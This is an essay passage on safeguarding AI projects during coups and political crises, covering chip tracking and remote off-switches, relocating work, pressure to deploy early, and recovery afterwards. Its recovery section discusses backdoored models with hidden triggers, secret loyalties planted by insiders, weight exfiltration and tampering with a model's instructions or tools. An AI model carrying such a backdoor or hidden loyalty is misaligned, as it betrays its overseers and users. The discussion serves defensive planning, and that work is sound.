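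The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion of chips. Permitted mechanisms include location checks over the internet and periodic on-site audits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, recommends audits for data centres with no outside connection. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, since a site that knows the date can hide the evidence.

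That version covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not cover the chips in American data centres. It may also not cover chips already installed abroad unless they change hands. Even if the final law keeps the one-year deadline, tracking might not begin until late 2027.

### Switching chips off from a distance

A remote off-switch could stop a captured chip from working, which location checks cannot do. The simplest design is a shutdown command sent over the network, but captors can block it by disconnecting the chip. A stronger design is a licence that expires, like the lapsing permissions for AI agents, so that the chip stops by itself if nobody renews the licence.

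An expiring chip licence works better against a lasting takeover than against a short one. If each licence lasts 14 days and a coup begins at a random moment, the licence has a 21% chance (3 in 14) of expiring within three days. But a regime that stays in power loses the use of the chips within two weeks unless it can defeat the mechanism. A one-day licence would certainly expire during a three-day coup, but a day-long failure of the renewal system could stop every chip that depends on it.

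There is little public evidence that AI chips already contain remote kill switches. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that in the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over its H20 chips and said American experts had revealed a way to track them and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the location checks it supports would not create a kill switch. Cloud companies can already cut off customers' accounts, but this works only while the company controls the site.

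An off-switch could cause serious accidents. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A mistake in a licensing system could stop thousands of data centres at once. An attacker who stole the signing key could shut them down deliberately, or could keep captured chips running.

Buyers may also refuse chips that a foreign government can disable. Even location tracking worries them. An expert quoted in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) thinks many would rightly be uncomfortable with the surveillance, and that restricting access to American AI encourages China to invest in its own. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, since either could make customers abroad stop trusting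 it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that tracking fits poorly with how companies build, deploy and move chips.

The most serious objection to a remote off switch for chips is that anyone who takes over the government that holds it also gains control of the switch. If the Commerce Department could disable any American chip, the leader of a self-coup in Washington could turn off the machines used by courts, opposition states or foreign allies. The switch would therefore make a coup in the United States more rewarding, even if it was meant to limit the damage from a coup in a small host country.

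Splitting control of the off-switch reduces this danger. Suppose three governments each hold a share of the renewal key and any two can renew licences. Plotters who capture one capital can't keep their own chips running without help, and they can't stop everyone else's. This arrangement still fails if two of the governments fall or collude, and it requires the US government to give allies a say over American hardware, which it has shown no sign of wanting to do. Until that changes, a general off-switch looks more dangerous than useful. A narrower one that covers only sites in high-risk countries and splits the key in this way is easier to justify.

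### Moving out in time

The remaining option is to move the chips out before anyone can seize the site, as the Soviet Union did with many of its nuclear weapons. In Sokolski and Tertrais's book, Sokov describes what started the withdrawal but warns that information about it is sketchy.

In January 1990, violence broke out in Baku, the capital of Soviet Azerbaijan. Nationalists reportedly attacked an air-defence unit that held nuclear weapons and captured its commander, but the troops held out because they had already dug trenches. At an airfield near the city, at least three bombers were about to fly nuclear weapons to Russia when a crowd of civilians blocked the runway. The airmen then heard that armed men were on their way. The captain of the first bomber had the crew fire its cannon into the concrete, gradually moving the line of fire towards the crowd until people ran. The bombers then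 took off. This account comes from an anonymous participant, and a second source confirmed its outline.

The military then withdrew tactical nuclear weapons from almost all the other republics, in near-complete secrecy. By the spring of 1991 they probably remained only in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up that December, 11 of its 15 republics had no nuclear weapons to dispute.

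In their haste, officers often sent weapons to whichever storage site was closest or had room, and the resulting overcrowding took about 15 years to fix. Sokov still concludes that the only sure protection is to remove weapons before events get out of control.

A data centre can't be moved the way Soviet warheads were. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 Nvidia chips running by December 2025. Nvidia fits 72 such chips into a rack that weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so moving them all would mean shipping roughly 1,400 racks, or 1,900 tonnes of delicate equipment. Aircraft could carry that over several days, but the chips would need more than 200 megawatts of power and a matching cooling system when they arrived. Soviet officers could fit extra warheads into an existing store, whereas a new data centre takes around two years to build.

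A project can move its work to another region and leave its chips behind. It needs a current copy of its data there, spare computing capacity and staff who have practised the switch. It can then delete the weights from the threatened site. Spare capacity is expensive. At the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues give, keeping 10 megawatts idle means giving up almost $20 million of revenue a month. The project can reduce this cost by using the spare machines for work that it can interrupt at short notice.

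The developer also has to decide when to move its work out of a country. The Soviet military didn't wait for unrest in each republic before acting, and a developer could move its most sensitive work out of several similar countries after a serious scare in one. A false alarm would cost it some money and might slow its service for a few days. However, the host government may take the move as a sign that the developer lacks confidence in it, and try to forbid it. The developer therefore has to secure the right to move data and work out at short notice in the original contract, while the host is still competing for the investment.

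## Resisting the pressure to act quickly

The threats that lead a developer to move its work out of a country can also lead it to rush that work. A company that expects soldiers or a hostile regulator to arrive next month may release a model this month, before its safety tests are complete. During an upheaval, political leaders, foreign rivals and developers may all act too soon because they expect to lose the chance to act later.

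### Who hurries and why

A leader who is about to lose office has little to lose by taking a risk. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modelled voters who know too little to judge a leader's decisions and so judge the results. Under those conditions, a leader may continue a failing war that well-informed voters would end, because ending it would mean losing office. In a hypothetical crisis, a president might have a 10% chance of staying in office by doing nothing and a 30% chance by ordering the use of an untested AI system. A president who cares only about staying in office would give the order even if the system had a 20% chance of causing a disaster, because the public would bear most of the harm.

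Leaders may gamble less often than this suggests. In *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans studied 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992 and found that those at greater risk of losing office started fewer international crises. This doesn't refute Downs and Rocke, who were explaining why leaders continue wars, not why they start them. The finding also may not apply to AI, because deploying an AI system is much easier than starting a war. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every leader at risk of losing office will take an extreme risk.

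Rivals hurry for a different reason. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why two sides fight when a deal would leave both better off. (This is Robert Powell, not the co-author of the coup data.) The difficulty is that a side that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep the deal once it is strong. The declining side foresees this and fights while it still can. In a simple version with patient sides, it attacks if

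Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the expected rise in the other side's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the declining side attacks when Δ is above 25 percentage points.

Powell finds the same mechanism in coups, civil wars and costly attempts to protect a policy from political opponents, so it can also operate in a lawful handover. An outgoing government that expects its successor to dismantle an AI programme has a reason to sign long contracts or deploy systems before it leaves.

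Developers have similar incentives. A released model is hard to withdraw, especially if the weights are public, so a developer that expects a new testing law may gain by releasing first. One that expects a takeover may want to finish a training run while it still controls the chips. These are inferences from incentives, and there is little evidence on what developers do in such situations.

### How a race erodes safety

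*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so a less skilled team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

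The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much each team would hate to see another succeed. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, each of the n teams chooses

s = μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. More enmity makes winning more valuable, so teams cut more corners. More teams have the same effect, because a team suffers from its own lack of precautions only if it wins, and in a crowded race it usually doesn't.

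The table applies the model's formulas with μ set to 1.

| Race | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Political upheaval is likely to raise enmity. Two claimants to the presidency, each backed by a different company, may not be able to tolerate each other's success the way two companies competing for customers can.

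In the model, a race has one winner and then ends. AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, so falling behind for a few months usually does much less harm than it would in the model. An upheaval could make this assumption more realistic, because whoever holds power afterward might shut the losers out for good.

### Rivals who might strike first

Foreign governments may also want to stop a project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a rival came close to building AI powerful enough to dominate them, states would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. They could then openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. According to the paper, this threat should discourage states from racing ahead, creating a standoff it calls mutual assured AI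 malfunction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that, unlike a race, such deterrence would slow both sides down.

An upheaval could break the standoff. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that it depends on rational actors controlling the most dangerous systems. During a disputed succession, a foreign government may not know who controls a project or what they intend. It might attack because it fears the likely winner, or because the project's defenders are distracted and it may not get another chance.

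Protecting an AI project from plotters can add to the pressure to act quickly, because isolated networks and strict vetting also keep out foreign saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert sabotage and hacking stopped working, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack alone. A project that strengthens its defences therefore has more need to reassure its rivals.

### The French nuclear test of April 1961

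The best-documented case of a closing window in a nuclear programme comes from French Algeria, as reconstructed by Tertrais in Sokolski and Tertrais's book. In April 1961 President Charles de Gaulle spoke for the first time of a sovereign Algerian state. On the night of 21 April, four generals led by Maurice Challe rebelled to prevent one. By the next morning they held Algiers and could count on about 25,000 troops. Scientists were preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan in the Sahara, some 1,000 miles to the south. They had postponed it to 1 May because the device needed more work.

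Tertrais concludes that de Gaulle brought the test forward within hours of learning about the coup. An officer at Reggan remembered that the decision to test on Monday 24 April was made on Saturday, but a document from the French atomic energy commission dates the formal order to Sunday. Meanwhile, Challe telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test and knew him well. According to Yves Rocard, one of the programme's leading physicists, Challe asked Thiry not to detonate the bomb: "keep it for us, it will always be useful."

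Both sides had some claim on the base. The test team reported to Paris, but the base got its supplies through Algiers, and the army's Sahara command was responsible for defending it. The general in charge of that command joined the rebels on Sunday, and his headquarters told the base to obey Challe. Thiry hesitated. Some accounts say he supported the rebels for a day, and others say he gave vague answers.

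The garrison's loyalty was also uncertain. More than 400 soldiers had come for an exercise linked to the test, and some units barely hid their sympathy for the rebels. The base commander kept the armoured troops out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. Jean Viard, who led the technical team, feared that the rebels would use the device to bargain with Paris, and urged Thiry to go ahead.

The weather affected the date too. Rising heat was making the instruments unreliable, and the test had to take place at dawn. The forecast for Monday was poor, so Thiry chose Tuesday. Pierre Billaud, the engineer in charge of the device, suspected that Thiry also used the forecast as an excuse to wait and see which side was winning. Viard sent out an empty, heavily guarded convoy as a decoy, while an engineer drove the bomb about 50 kilometres to its tower in his own small Citroën.

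Sand then began to blow across the site. Billaud said that in normal circumstances the team should have postponed the test, but Thiry let it go ahead at 6:05 on Tuesday morning. The team had expected a yield of 6 to 18 kilotons, but a classified French report puts it at 0.7 to 1.2. Billaud blamed the heat and sand for a burst of neutrons that came five millionths of a second too early. The analyst Jean-Damien Pô writes that the team hadn't finished preparing the part that releases the neutrons when the order came from Paris. On either account, haste probably spoiled the test. The test also came too late to affect the coup, because the generals had given up at about two o'clock that morning, though nobody at Reggan knew.

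Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) traces the popular version of this story, in which French scientists blew up the bomb to keep it from the rebels, to a two-page article from 1968. The article was based largely on one unnamed participant, and people embellished the story as they retold it. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins once repeated it, but after talking to French officials he wrote in 2008 that it belonged in the category of "never happened".

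Tertrais replies that neither version is accurate. Politics did change the date of the test, but three people who worked closely with de Gaulle said his main aim was to show the rebels and the world that he was in charge. If he had feared that the rebels would capture the device, he could have ordered the team to destroy it immediately. Fear of capture had more influence at Reggan than in Paris. There is no evidence that the rebels planned to seize the device, and they would have struggled to use it as a weapon.

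Jenkins later seems to have softened his view. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) says the generals "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device". In an article about his book, Jenkins wrote that a nuclear weapon might have little military use in a divided army but tremendous psychological value. That fits Tertrais's account, in which both sides cared about the bomb mainly as a symbol. A leader in a crisis could also value an AI launch as a symbol, whatever the state of its safety tests.

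### China's tests of 1966 and 1967

Three more tests for comparison took place during China's Cultural Revolution. In one, in October 1966, China fired a missile with a 12-kiloton nuclear warhead over its own population, and the warhead exploded at its intended location. Nie Rongzhen, who led the weapons programme and was apparently under pressure from radicals, called the test "somewhat risky" and said the results of a failure would have been "too ghastly to contemplate".

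Early in 1967, rival factions fought over the weapons programme, and the military commander in Xinjiang threatened to seize the test site. In March the government imposed martial law in the province where China made its warheads and put the army in charge of the main factory. Stokes's chapter in the same book says that after three months the situation was stable enough for China to test its first hydrogen bomb, which worked. Another test fizzled that December, which Tertrais's list of nuclear incidents attributes to a hasty detonation.

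Of the three French and Chinese tests that these accounts link to haste or political pressure, two fizzled and the other endangered Chinese cities. A fourth test, which followed a return to order, succeeded, but that order came from military rule, after soldiers had killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper building. Four tests can't prove much, especially since people are more likely to look for signs of haste after a failure.

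### When waiting is worthwhile

A simple model can show how the danger of seizure affects the best time to deploy an AI system. Suppose the system has a chance r of causing a serious accident if the developer deploys it today, and safety work reduces that chance at a rate of g a month. Meanwhile, someone may seize the system, at a rate of h a month. If A is the harm from an accident and B the harm from a seizure, deploying after t months has an expected cost of

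r·A·exp(−(h + g)t) + B(1 − exp(−ht)).

The first part is the harm from an accident. It falls over time because the system gets safer, and because the developer can't deploy a system that someone has already taken. The second part is the harm from a seizure before deployment, which rises over time. The total is lowest at

t = (1/g) × ln[(h + g)·r·A / (h·B)],

or at zero if this comes out negative.

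The table uses invented values of 0.2 for r, 0.1 for g, 100 units of harm for an accident and 50 for a seizure. Deploying immediately always gives an expected harm of 20 units.

| Monthly danger of seizure (h) | Best wait | Expected harm with the best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 months | 11 |
| 0.02 | 9 months | 15 |
| 0.05 | 2 months | Just under 20 |
| 0.2 | None | 20 |

With these numbers, deploying immediately is best only if h is above about 0.067, which means more than an even chance of seizure within a year. Few countries are ever in that much danger. But in a severe crisis where h is 0.2, the model gives an expected harm of 43 for a developer that waits nine months, more than twice the expected harm of deploying at once.

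That result depends on the doubtful assumption that deployment ends the danger of seizure. Detonating the device at Reggan did end it, because the explosion destroyed the device. But an AI model still exists after its release, and serving customers puts its weights on more machines. Publishing the weights would make theft unnecessary, since anyone could download them, including the plotters.

Suppose instead that h is 0.2 for six months and then falls to zero. The loss from waiting until the crisis ends is about 38. The loss from deploying at once is still 20 if deployment removes all the danger of seizure, but it rises to 43 if half the danger remains and 55 if all of it does. Deploying at once is better than waiting only if it removes more than about 62% of the danger. Executives who want to hurry should therefore have to explain how a release would make the system harder to seize or less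 useful to whoever seized it.

The model also leaves out the benefits of deployment. For a country where the chance of seizure is only 1% a year, the optimal wait it calculates is more than three years, which no company would accept. The model is more useful for comparing levels of danger than for choosing a deployment date.

### Reducing the pressure to hurry

The best remedy is to make seizure less likely, which gives people less reason to rush. In the table, reducing h from 0.05 to 0.01 extends the best wait from 2 to 15 months and nearly halves the expected harm. One way to lower the risk of seizure is to split the key to the weights among people in several countries.

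A developer can also decide in advance which test results would justify a release. A limit that officials choose under a deadline, with the results already in front of them, is likely to be looser than one set beforehand. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that scientists on the Manhattan Project feared the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. The project went ahead after calculations put the risk below that.

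Someone who doesn't answer to the person demanding the release should confirm that the model meets the criteria. Thiry had the authority to stop the test, but he had to decide alone, under pressure from both sides. The criteria may turn out to be wrong, so the company needs a way to change them. It could delay any relaxation by 30 days, so that an executive couldn't lower the standard and release the model the same afternoon.

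A compulsory delay, such as a company rule barring any major release for a month after an upheaval begins, is a blunter version of the same idea. With the invented numbers above, and assuming that deployment ends the danger, the delay makes the outcome about 4 units worse if h stays at 0.2. If the coup collapses after three days, as those of 1961 and August 1991 did, and h then falls to 0.02, the delay makes the outcome about 4 units better, because the developer can go back to waiting for a safer system. A one-month delay is therefore worthwhile if the crisis has roughly an even chance of ending quickly. The rule should exempt security fixes and shutdowns. It also needs people outside the country who can withhold a key until the month is over, because a leader carrying out a self-coup would cancel a rule that existed only on paper.

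Reassuring rivals reduces the chance that they will attack first. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled states whose military investments would quickly make them stronger. In their model, which Monteiro summarises in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, preventive war happens only when rivals are unsure whether a state is investing. If rivals can see the decision, the state doesn't make an investment that would provoke an attack.

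Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know one another's skill seems to conflict with this, but the two models are about different information. A rival needs to know whether a project is building something that threatens it, not how good the project's researchers are. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site's code and report only whether it complies with agreed limits, though they call this speculative. Governments would need to authorise such inspections before a crisis and let them continue through a disputed succession, when nobody may have clear authority to admit an inspector.

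### When haste is justified

Some steps should be quick. Cancelling a suspect's password, pausing research agents and moving work out of a threatened region all become harder as a crisis develops, and staff can usually reverse them. The hurried Soviet withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons was worthwhile despite the disorder it caused.

A developer faces a harder decision when deploying a new system early would protect people. If plotters already have a model that is good at hacking, hospitals, banks and the legislature may urgently need one that finds and repairs weaknesses in their software. A small risk of accidents could be worth accepting, and the developer can limit it by giving the tool only to defenders and removing abilities they don't need. Such a release meets the test in the waiting model because it would make a seizure of power both less likely and less harmful.

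Showing that the government is still in charge is a much weaker reason. De Gaulle went on television on Sunday evening and called on the population to support him. The generals gave up before the bomb went off, so the explosion can't have persuaded them.

### Whether upheaval slows AI down

Some people who worry about advanced AI might welcome a slowdown, even one caused by a political crisis. Investors avoid countries where they expect a coup, skilled staff leave, and damaged data centres can stay closed for months. If AI is advancing faster than people can make it safe, a year's delay could help.

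But governments often protect the projects they value most. China's nuclear scientists split into rival factions in September 1966, but the country still tested a hydrogen bomb the following June, less than three years after its first atomic bomb. France took more than eight years to go from one to the other. The two programmes differed in many other ways, but China's shows that a state in turmoil can continue an advanced weapons project at speed. A state in turmoil might also keep an AI project moving quickly, but without the project's inspectors.

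A slowdown in one country also leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. If American companies lost six months to a constitutional crisis, Chinese companies could catch up, and the Americans might take less care over safety to recover their lead. An upheaval that affected every leading country at once would avoid this, but it would destroy much of the cooperation that AI safety depends on.

Extra time makes AI safer only if people use it for safety work. In the waiting model, with h at 0.02, the best wait is nine months when that work cuts the risk of an accident by about 10% a month. If the crisis scatters the safety team and the rate falls to 2% a month, the best wait drops to zero, because waiting then adds more risk of seizure than it removes in accident risk. A project can guard against this by placing part of its safety team in another country, with enough computing power and money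 to keep working if it loses contact with headquarters.

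## Restoring control after the crisis

When the crisis ends, nobody yet knows who copied the weights or what was changed, even if the chips are still in their racks and the models answer questions as before. A safety team that kept working abroad is well placed to start the recovery, because it may be the only part of the project that the plotters never controlled.

### The order of the work

The first task is to establish who now has lawful authority, because that person or body will decide who can use the models. Staff can consult the outside bodies that the project named in advance. If the plotters have captured those bodies, people abroad who hold shares of the key to the weights should keep their shares until the old legislature meets or the country holds a free election.

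Staff can make the systems safe while they wait. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on hidden sabotage in systems of AI agents, recommends cancelling the agents' credentials, cutting their outside connections and making shared storage read-only. These steps help even if nobody knows where the sabotage is.

The project can then count its assets, find out what someone copied or changed, retest its models and decide what to do with work done while oversight was interrupted. Staff and AI agents should regain full access last, and gradually. Inspectors should watch from the beginning, because someone doing the checks may have helped the plotters.

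There is little research on this stage. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and recorded 452 safeguards. Only 14 of these repair a compromised system, and two support recovery afterwards. Companies may have unpublished plans, but experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked writing incident-response playbooks third among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security.

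Some of the checks can give a firm answer and others can't.

| Question | Check | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Are any chips missing? | Count them against a list of serial numbers | Yes or no |
| Did anyone alter the stored weights? | Compare fingerprints | Yes or no, if the old fingerprint is genuine |
| Did anyone copy the weights? | Study logs and interview staff | Yes or "probably not" |
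| Does a model have hidden behaviour? | Audit and test it | Yes or "probably not" |

### Comparing fingerprints

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit number, and changing a single model weight gives a completely different result. The chance that an altered file would match by accident is about 1 in 10^77, and nobody has published a practical way to make one match on purpose.

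*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to record fingerprints. The developer lists a model's files and their fingerprints, then signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. After a crisis, investigators recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with the list. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), this can take several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about ten times as long.

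Plotters who have the signing key can alter a model and sign a new list of fingerprints that matches it. The project therefore needs a copy of the original list somewhere they can't reach, with proof of when it arrived. Each legitimate update also needs a new fingerprint, because a developer that records fingerprints only for major releases will find mismatches it can't explain after a crisis.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the model file is the same as before the crisis. If someone poisoned the training data a year earlier, the compromised model will still match. Investigators also need to check more than the weights, because a usurper could change a model's behaviour by adding a line to its startup instructions, or by altering its stored memories or the tools it uses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that comparing weights alone can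 miss the most likely places for tampering.

### Looking for copies

No similar test can prove that nobody copied the weights. Investigators can find evidence of a copy, but finding none only makes a copy less likely. As a hypothetical example, suppose there was a 30% chance that someone copied the weights, and an 80% chance that the logs would show it if they had. If the logs show nothing, the chance of a copy falls to about 8%. If the plotters controlled the logs and there was only a 20% chance that a copy would show up in them, the chance of a copy falls only to about 26%.

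Records of network traffic may not settle the question either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that vast amounts of data leave a data centre in normal use. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, conclude that monitoring a model's responses can limit leaks through those responses but can't rule them out, because a server has to send its users something.

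If plotters could reach unencrypted weights, the project should assume they have a copy. It can replace its passwords and keys, and warn cloud companies and foreign governments to watch for the model. It can also help hospitals and banks fix the software weaknesses the model can find. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) lists forensic watermarks, identifying marks hidden in the weights, among the possible defences. If every copy has a different mark, the developer may be able to tell which one leaked.

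### Retesting the models and sorting the work

A developer should usually replace an altered model instead of trying to repair it, because the model may contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when it receives a certain trigger. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, studied backdoors in a programme lasting several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors stay dormant during normal testing. Working backwards to the trigger was arguably the most successful way to detect a backdoor, but large language models accept so many possible inputs that traditional detection methods become impractical. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is also an unsolved problem, and defenders can't be certain afterwards that the model is clean.

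The safest choice is therefore the last pre-crisis version of the model whose fingerprint matches. Staff should still audit it for secret loyalties, as they would a new model, because an insider may have prepared the plot months earlier. They should repeat the ordinary safety tests too, since someone may have changed the filters and software around the model.

The project should keep models trained during the gap as sealed evidence and not use them. This is affordable after a short crisis. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing six months of work at a 100-megawatt data centre would cost nearly $1.2 billion, so after a long crisis the developer will want to save what it can. It can start with code and data, which are easier for people to read and check than weights. It also has to trace any later models that learned from a suspect one, in case they inherited a secret loyalty.

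Models released during the gap are harder to deal with. If a hospital already depends on one, switching it off immediately could harm patients. The developer can cut the model's access to other systems and run the older version alongside it until the hospital is ready to switch.

### Bringing back overseers and staff

A usurper may have dismissed some inspectors and appointed others. If the lawful government confirms them, the dismissed inspectors should return first and review every approval their replacements gave.

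Some staff will have helped the usurpers willingly and others under threat. Courts may need years to tell them apart, but the project needs its engineers within days. It can issue new credentials in person, limit each employee's access and require two people for any sensitive action until investigators finish their interviews. Dismissing everyone who stayed at work would remove many of the people who know what happened.

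### Nunn-Lugar and the science centres

The closest precedent is the help the United States and its allies gave after the Soviet collapse. In November 1991, three months after the failed coup in Moscow, Congress adopted a proposal by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million on securing, moving and destroying Soviet weapons.

Many in Congress saw this as an emergency measure, but the work lasted more than two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. By 2013 the United States was spending about $1.65 billion a year on this and related programmes around the world. The Energy Department's work on securing nuclear materials alone received about $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014.

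The Nunn-Lugar programme deactivated more than 7,500 warheads, according to The Reagan Vision's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program (CTR)*. The US government's own 2006 review, *Detailed Information on the Cooperative Threat Reduction Assessment*, rated the programme "effective". Nobody can count the thefts it prevented, so it is easier to show that the programme destroyed weapons than that it stopped them from spreading.

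Between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists had worked in Soviet institutes, and many of them lost pay or work. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to open a science centre in Moscow that would pay them for peaceful research, for example on cancer drugs. A second centre followed in Kiev. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reports that senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, about five times the average Russian wage. By March 2001 the centres had provided $328.5 million for projects, about half of it from the US government.

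GAO also found large gaps. About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, between 9% and 22% of the estimated total. Three-quarters of them spent at most four and a half months of that year on the projects, and auditors had no right to track what they did the rest of the time. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never applied, so the centres had no access to their scientists.

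*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* provides the best evidence that the grants worked. In its survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, roughly 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Western grants significantly reduced this willingness, while Russian grants did not. But the survey measured only what scientists said they might do, and those who sought Western grants may have been less willing to begin with.

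Critics also argued that the money kept weapons institutes open. Henry Sokolski told The Moscow Times (2011) that this probably cancelled out any good the Moscow centre had done. An earlier review, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), found no evidence that grants supported military work. Both could be right, because the grants also helped pay for the institutes' electricity and heating.

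A similar Energy Department programme had clearer faults. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that the programme had paid many scientists who claimed no weapons experience, and told the department to work out when to stop helping each country and institute. According to FEDweek, officials at ten institutes told GAO that the programme helped them recruit younger scientists, although its purpose was to move existing weapons scientists into civilian jobs.

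### The uranium missing from Sukhumi

Foreign money didn't help at sites that nobody could enter. In 1992 a physics institute in Sukhumi, in the Georgian region of Abkhazia, had up to two kilograms of highly enriched uranium on its inventory. Then war broke out and Abkhazia split from Georgia. Russian inspectors didn't get back in until 1997, when they found the site abandoned and the uranium gone, according to *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002). International inspectors found none there in 2001 either.

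The Moscow Times' *In Stalin's Bomb Laboratory, Dreams of Preservation* reports instead that a United Nations inspection concluded all the nuclear material was in order. Two kilograms is also far less than the 25 that international inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. But if the uranium did disappear, thieves had up to five years to take it while nobody was checking.

Foreign help arrived in time in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital. The US Energy Department improved security at another physics institute there in 1996. The Carnegie Endowment reported that an American and British operation flew out the institute's nuclear material two years later, including about four kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Georgia's government could let the foreign teams in because it controlled Tbilisi, unlike Sukhumi.

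### What carries over to AI

An AI model can fall behind its competitors within months, whereas the Sukhumi uranium would be as usable today as it was in 1992. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that a thief who copies a model slowly enough may find it worthless by the time the copy is complete. The first weeks of an AI recovery therefore matter most, and help that takes three years to organise would come too late. But an old model can still do harm, for example by attacking software that nobody has updated.

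Soviet scientists had few other ways to earn a living, so a small grant could influence them, but AI researchers can often find well-paid work at another company or abroad. Most of these moves are harmless. The main worry is the few people who could help usurpers run or improve a stolen model. A recovery fund should identify those people first and offer them safe, well-paid work for a fixed period. This would avoid the Energy Department's mistake of paying people who had no weapons experience.

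Experts who stay in the country can still pass their knowledge abroad. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe how Soviet expertise increasingly leaked through experts training foreigners at home. In 1998, for instance, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. AI researchers can also teach foreign colleagues by video call.

Ownership is another difference. The Soviet weapons institutes belonged to the state, so foreign governments could negotiate with Moscow. Restoring control of AI may also require agreement from the developer, the cloud company that owns the data center, and important customers. Public money could also end up subsidizing a rich company, so governments should spend it mainly on inspectors and independent tests.

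### Help from abroad

Foreign governments and companies can help without seeming to take over if the lawful government invites them, the task is narrow and the arrangement has an end date. The science centres had a joint board of funders and host countries, and the host government had to approve each project. This protected Russia's independence, but it also let Russia keep the centres out of the four biological institutes.

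Foreign help with AI is more delicate because anyone who handles the weights could keep a copy. Fingerprints offer a way for foreigners to help without handling them. Spoczynski and Melara describe a system that lets several parties check a model without seeing its weights. A foreign testing institute could keep the list of fingerprints from before the crisis and confirm that the current ones match. Rival AI companies have useful skills but would gain a lot from seeing the model. They should therefore lend computers or test questions and leave the examination to others.

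If nobody has clear authority to invite foreign help, other governments can still act within their own borders. During Syria's civil war, American officials thought that securing the country's chemical weapons would probably require ground troops, so the United States helped neighbouring countries strengthen their borders instead. If an AI model were stolen, governments could similarly ask their own cloud companies to search for it and help their own hospitals and banks repair software. In Libya, forces aligned with the United States took the riskier course of securing the country's chemical weapons after the regime fell in 2011, before the new government agreed to work with international inspectors on destroying them.

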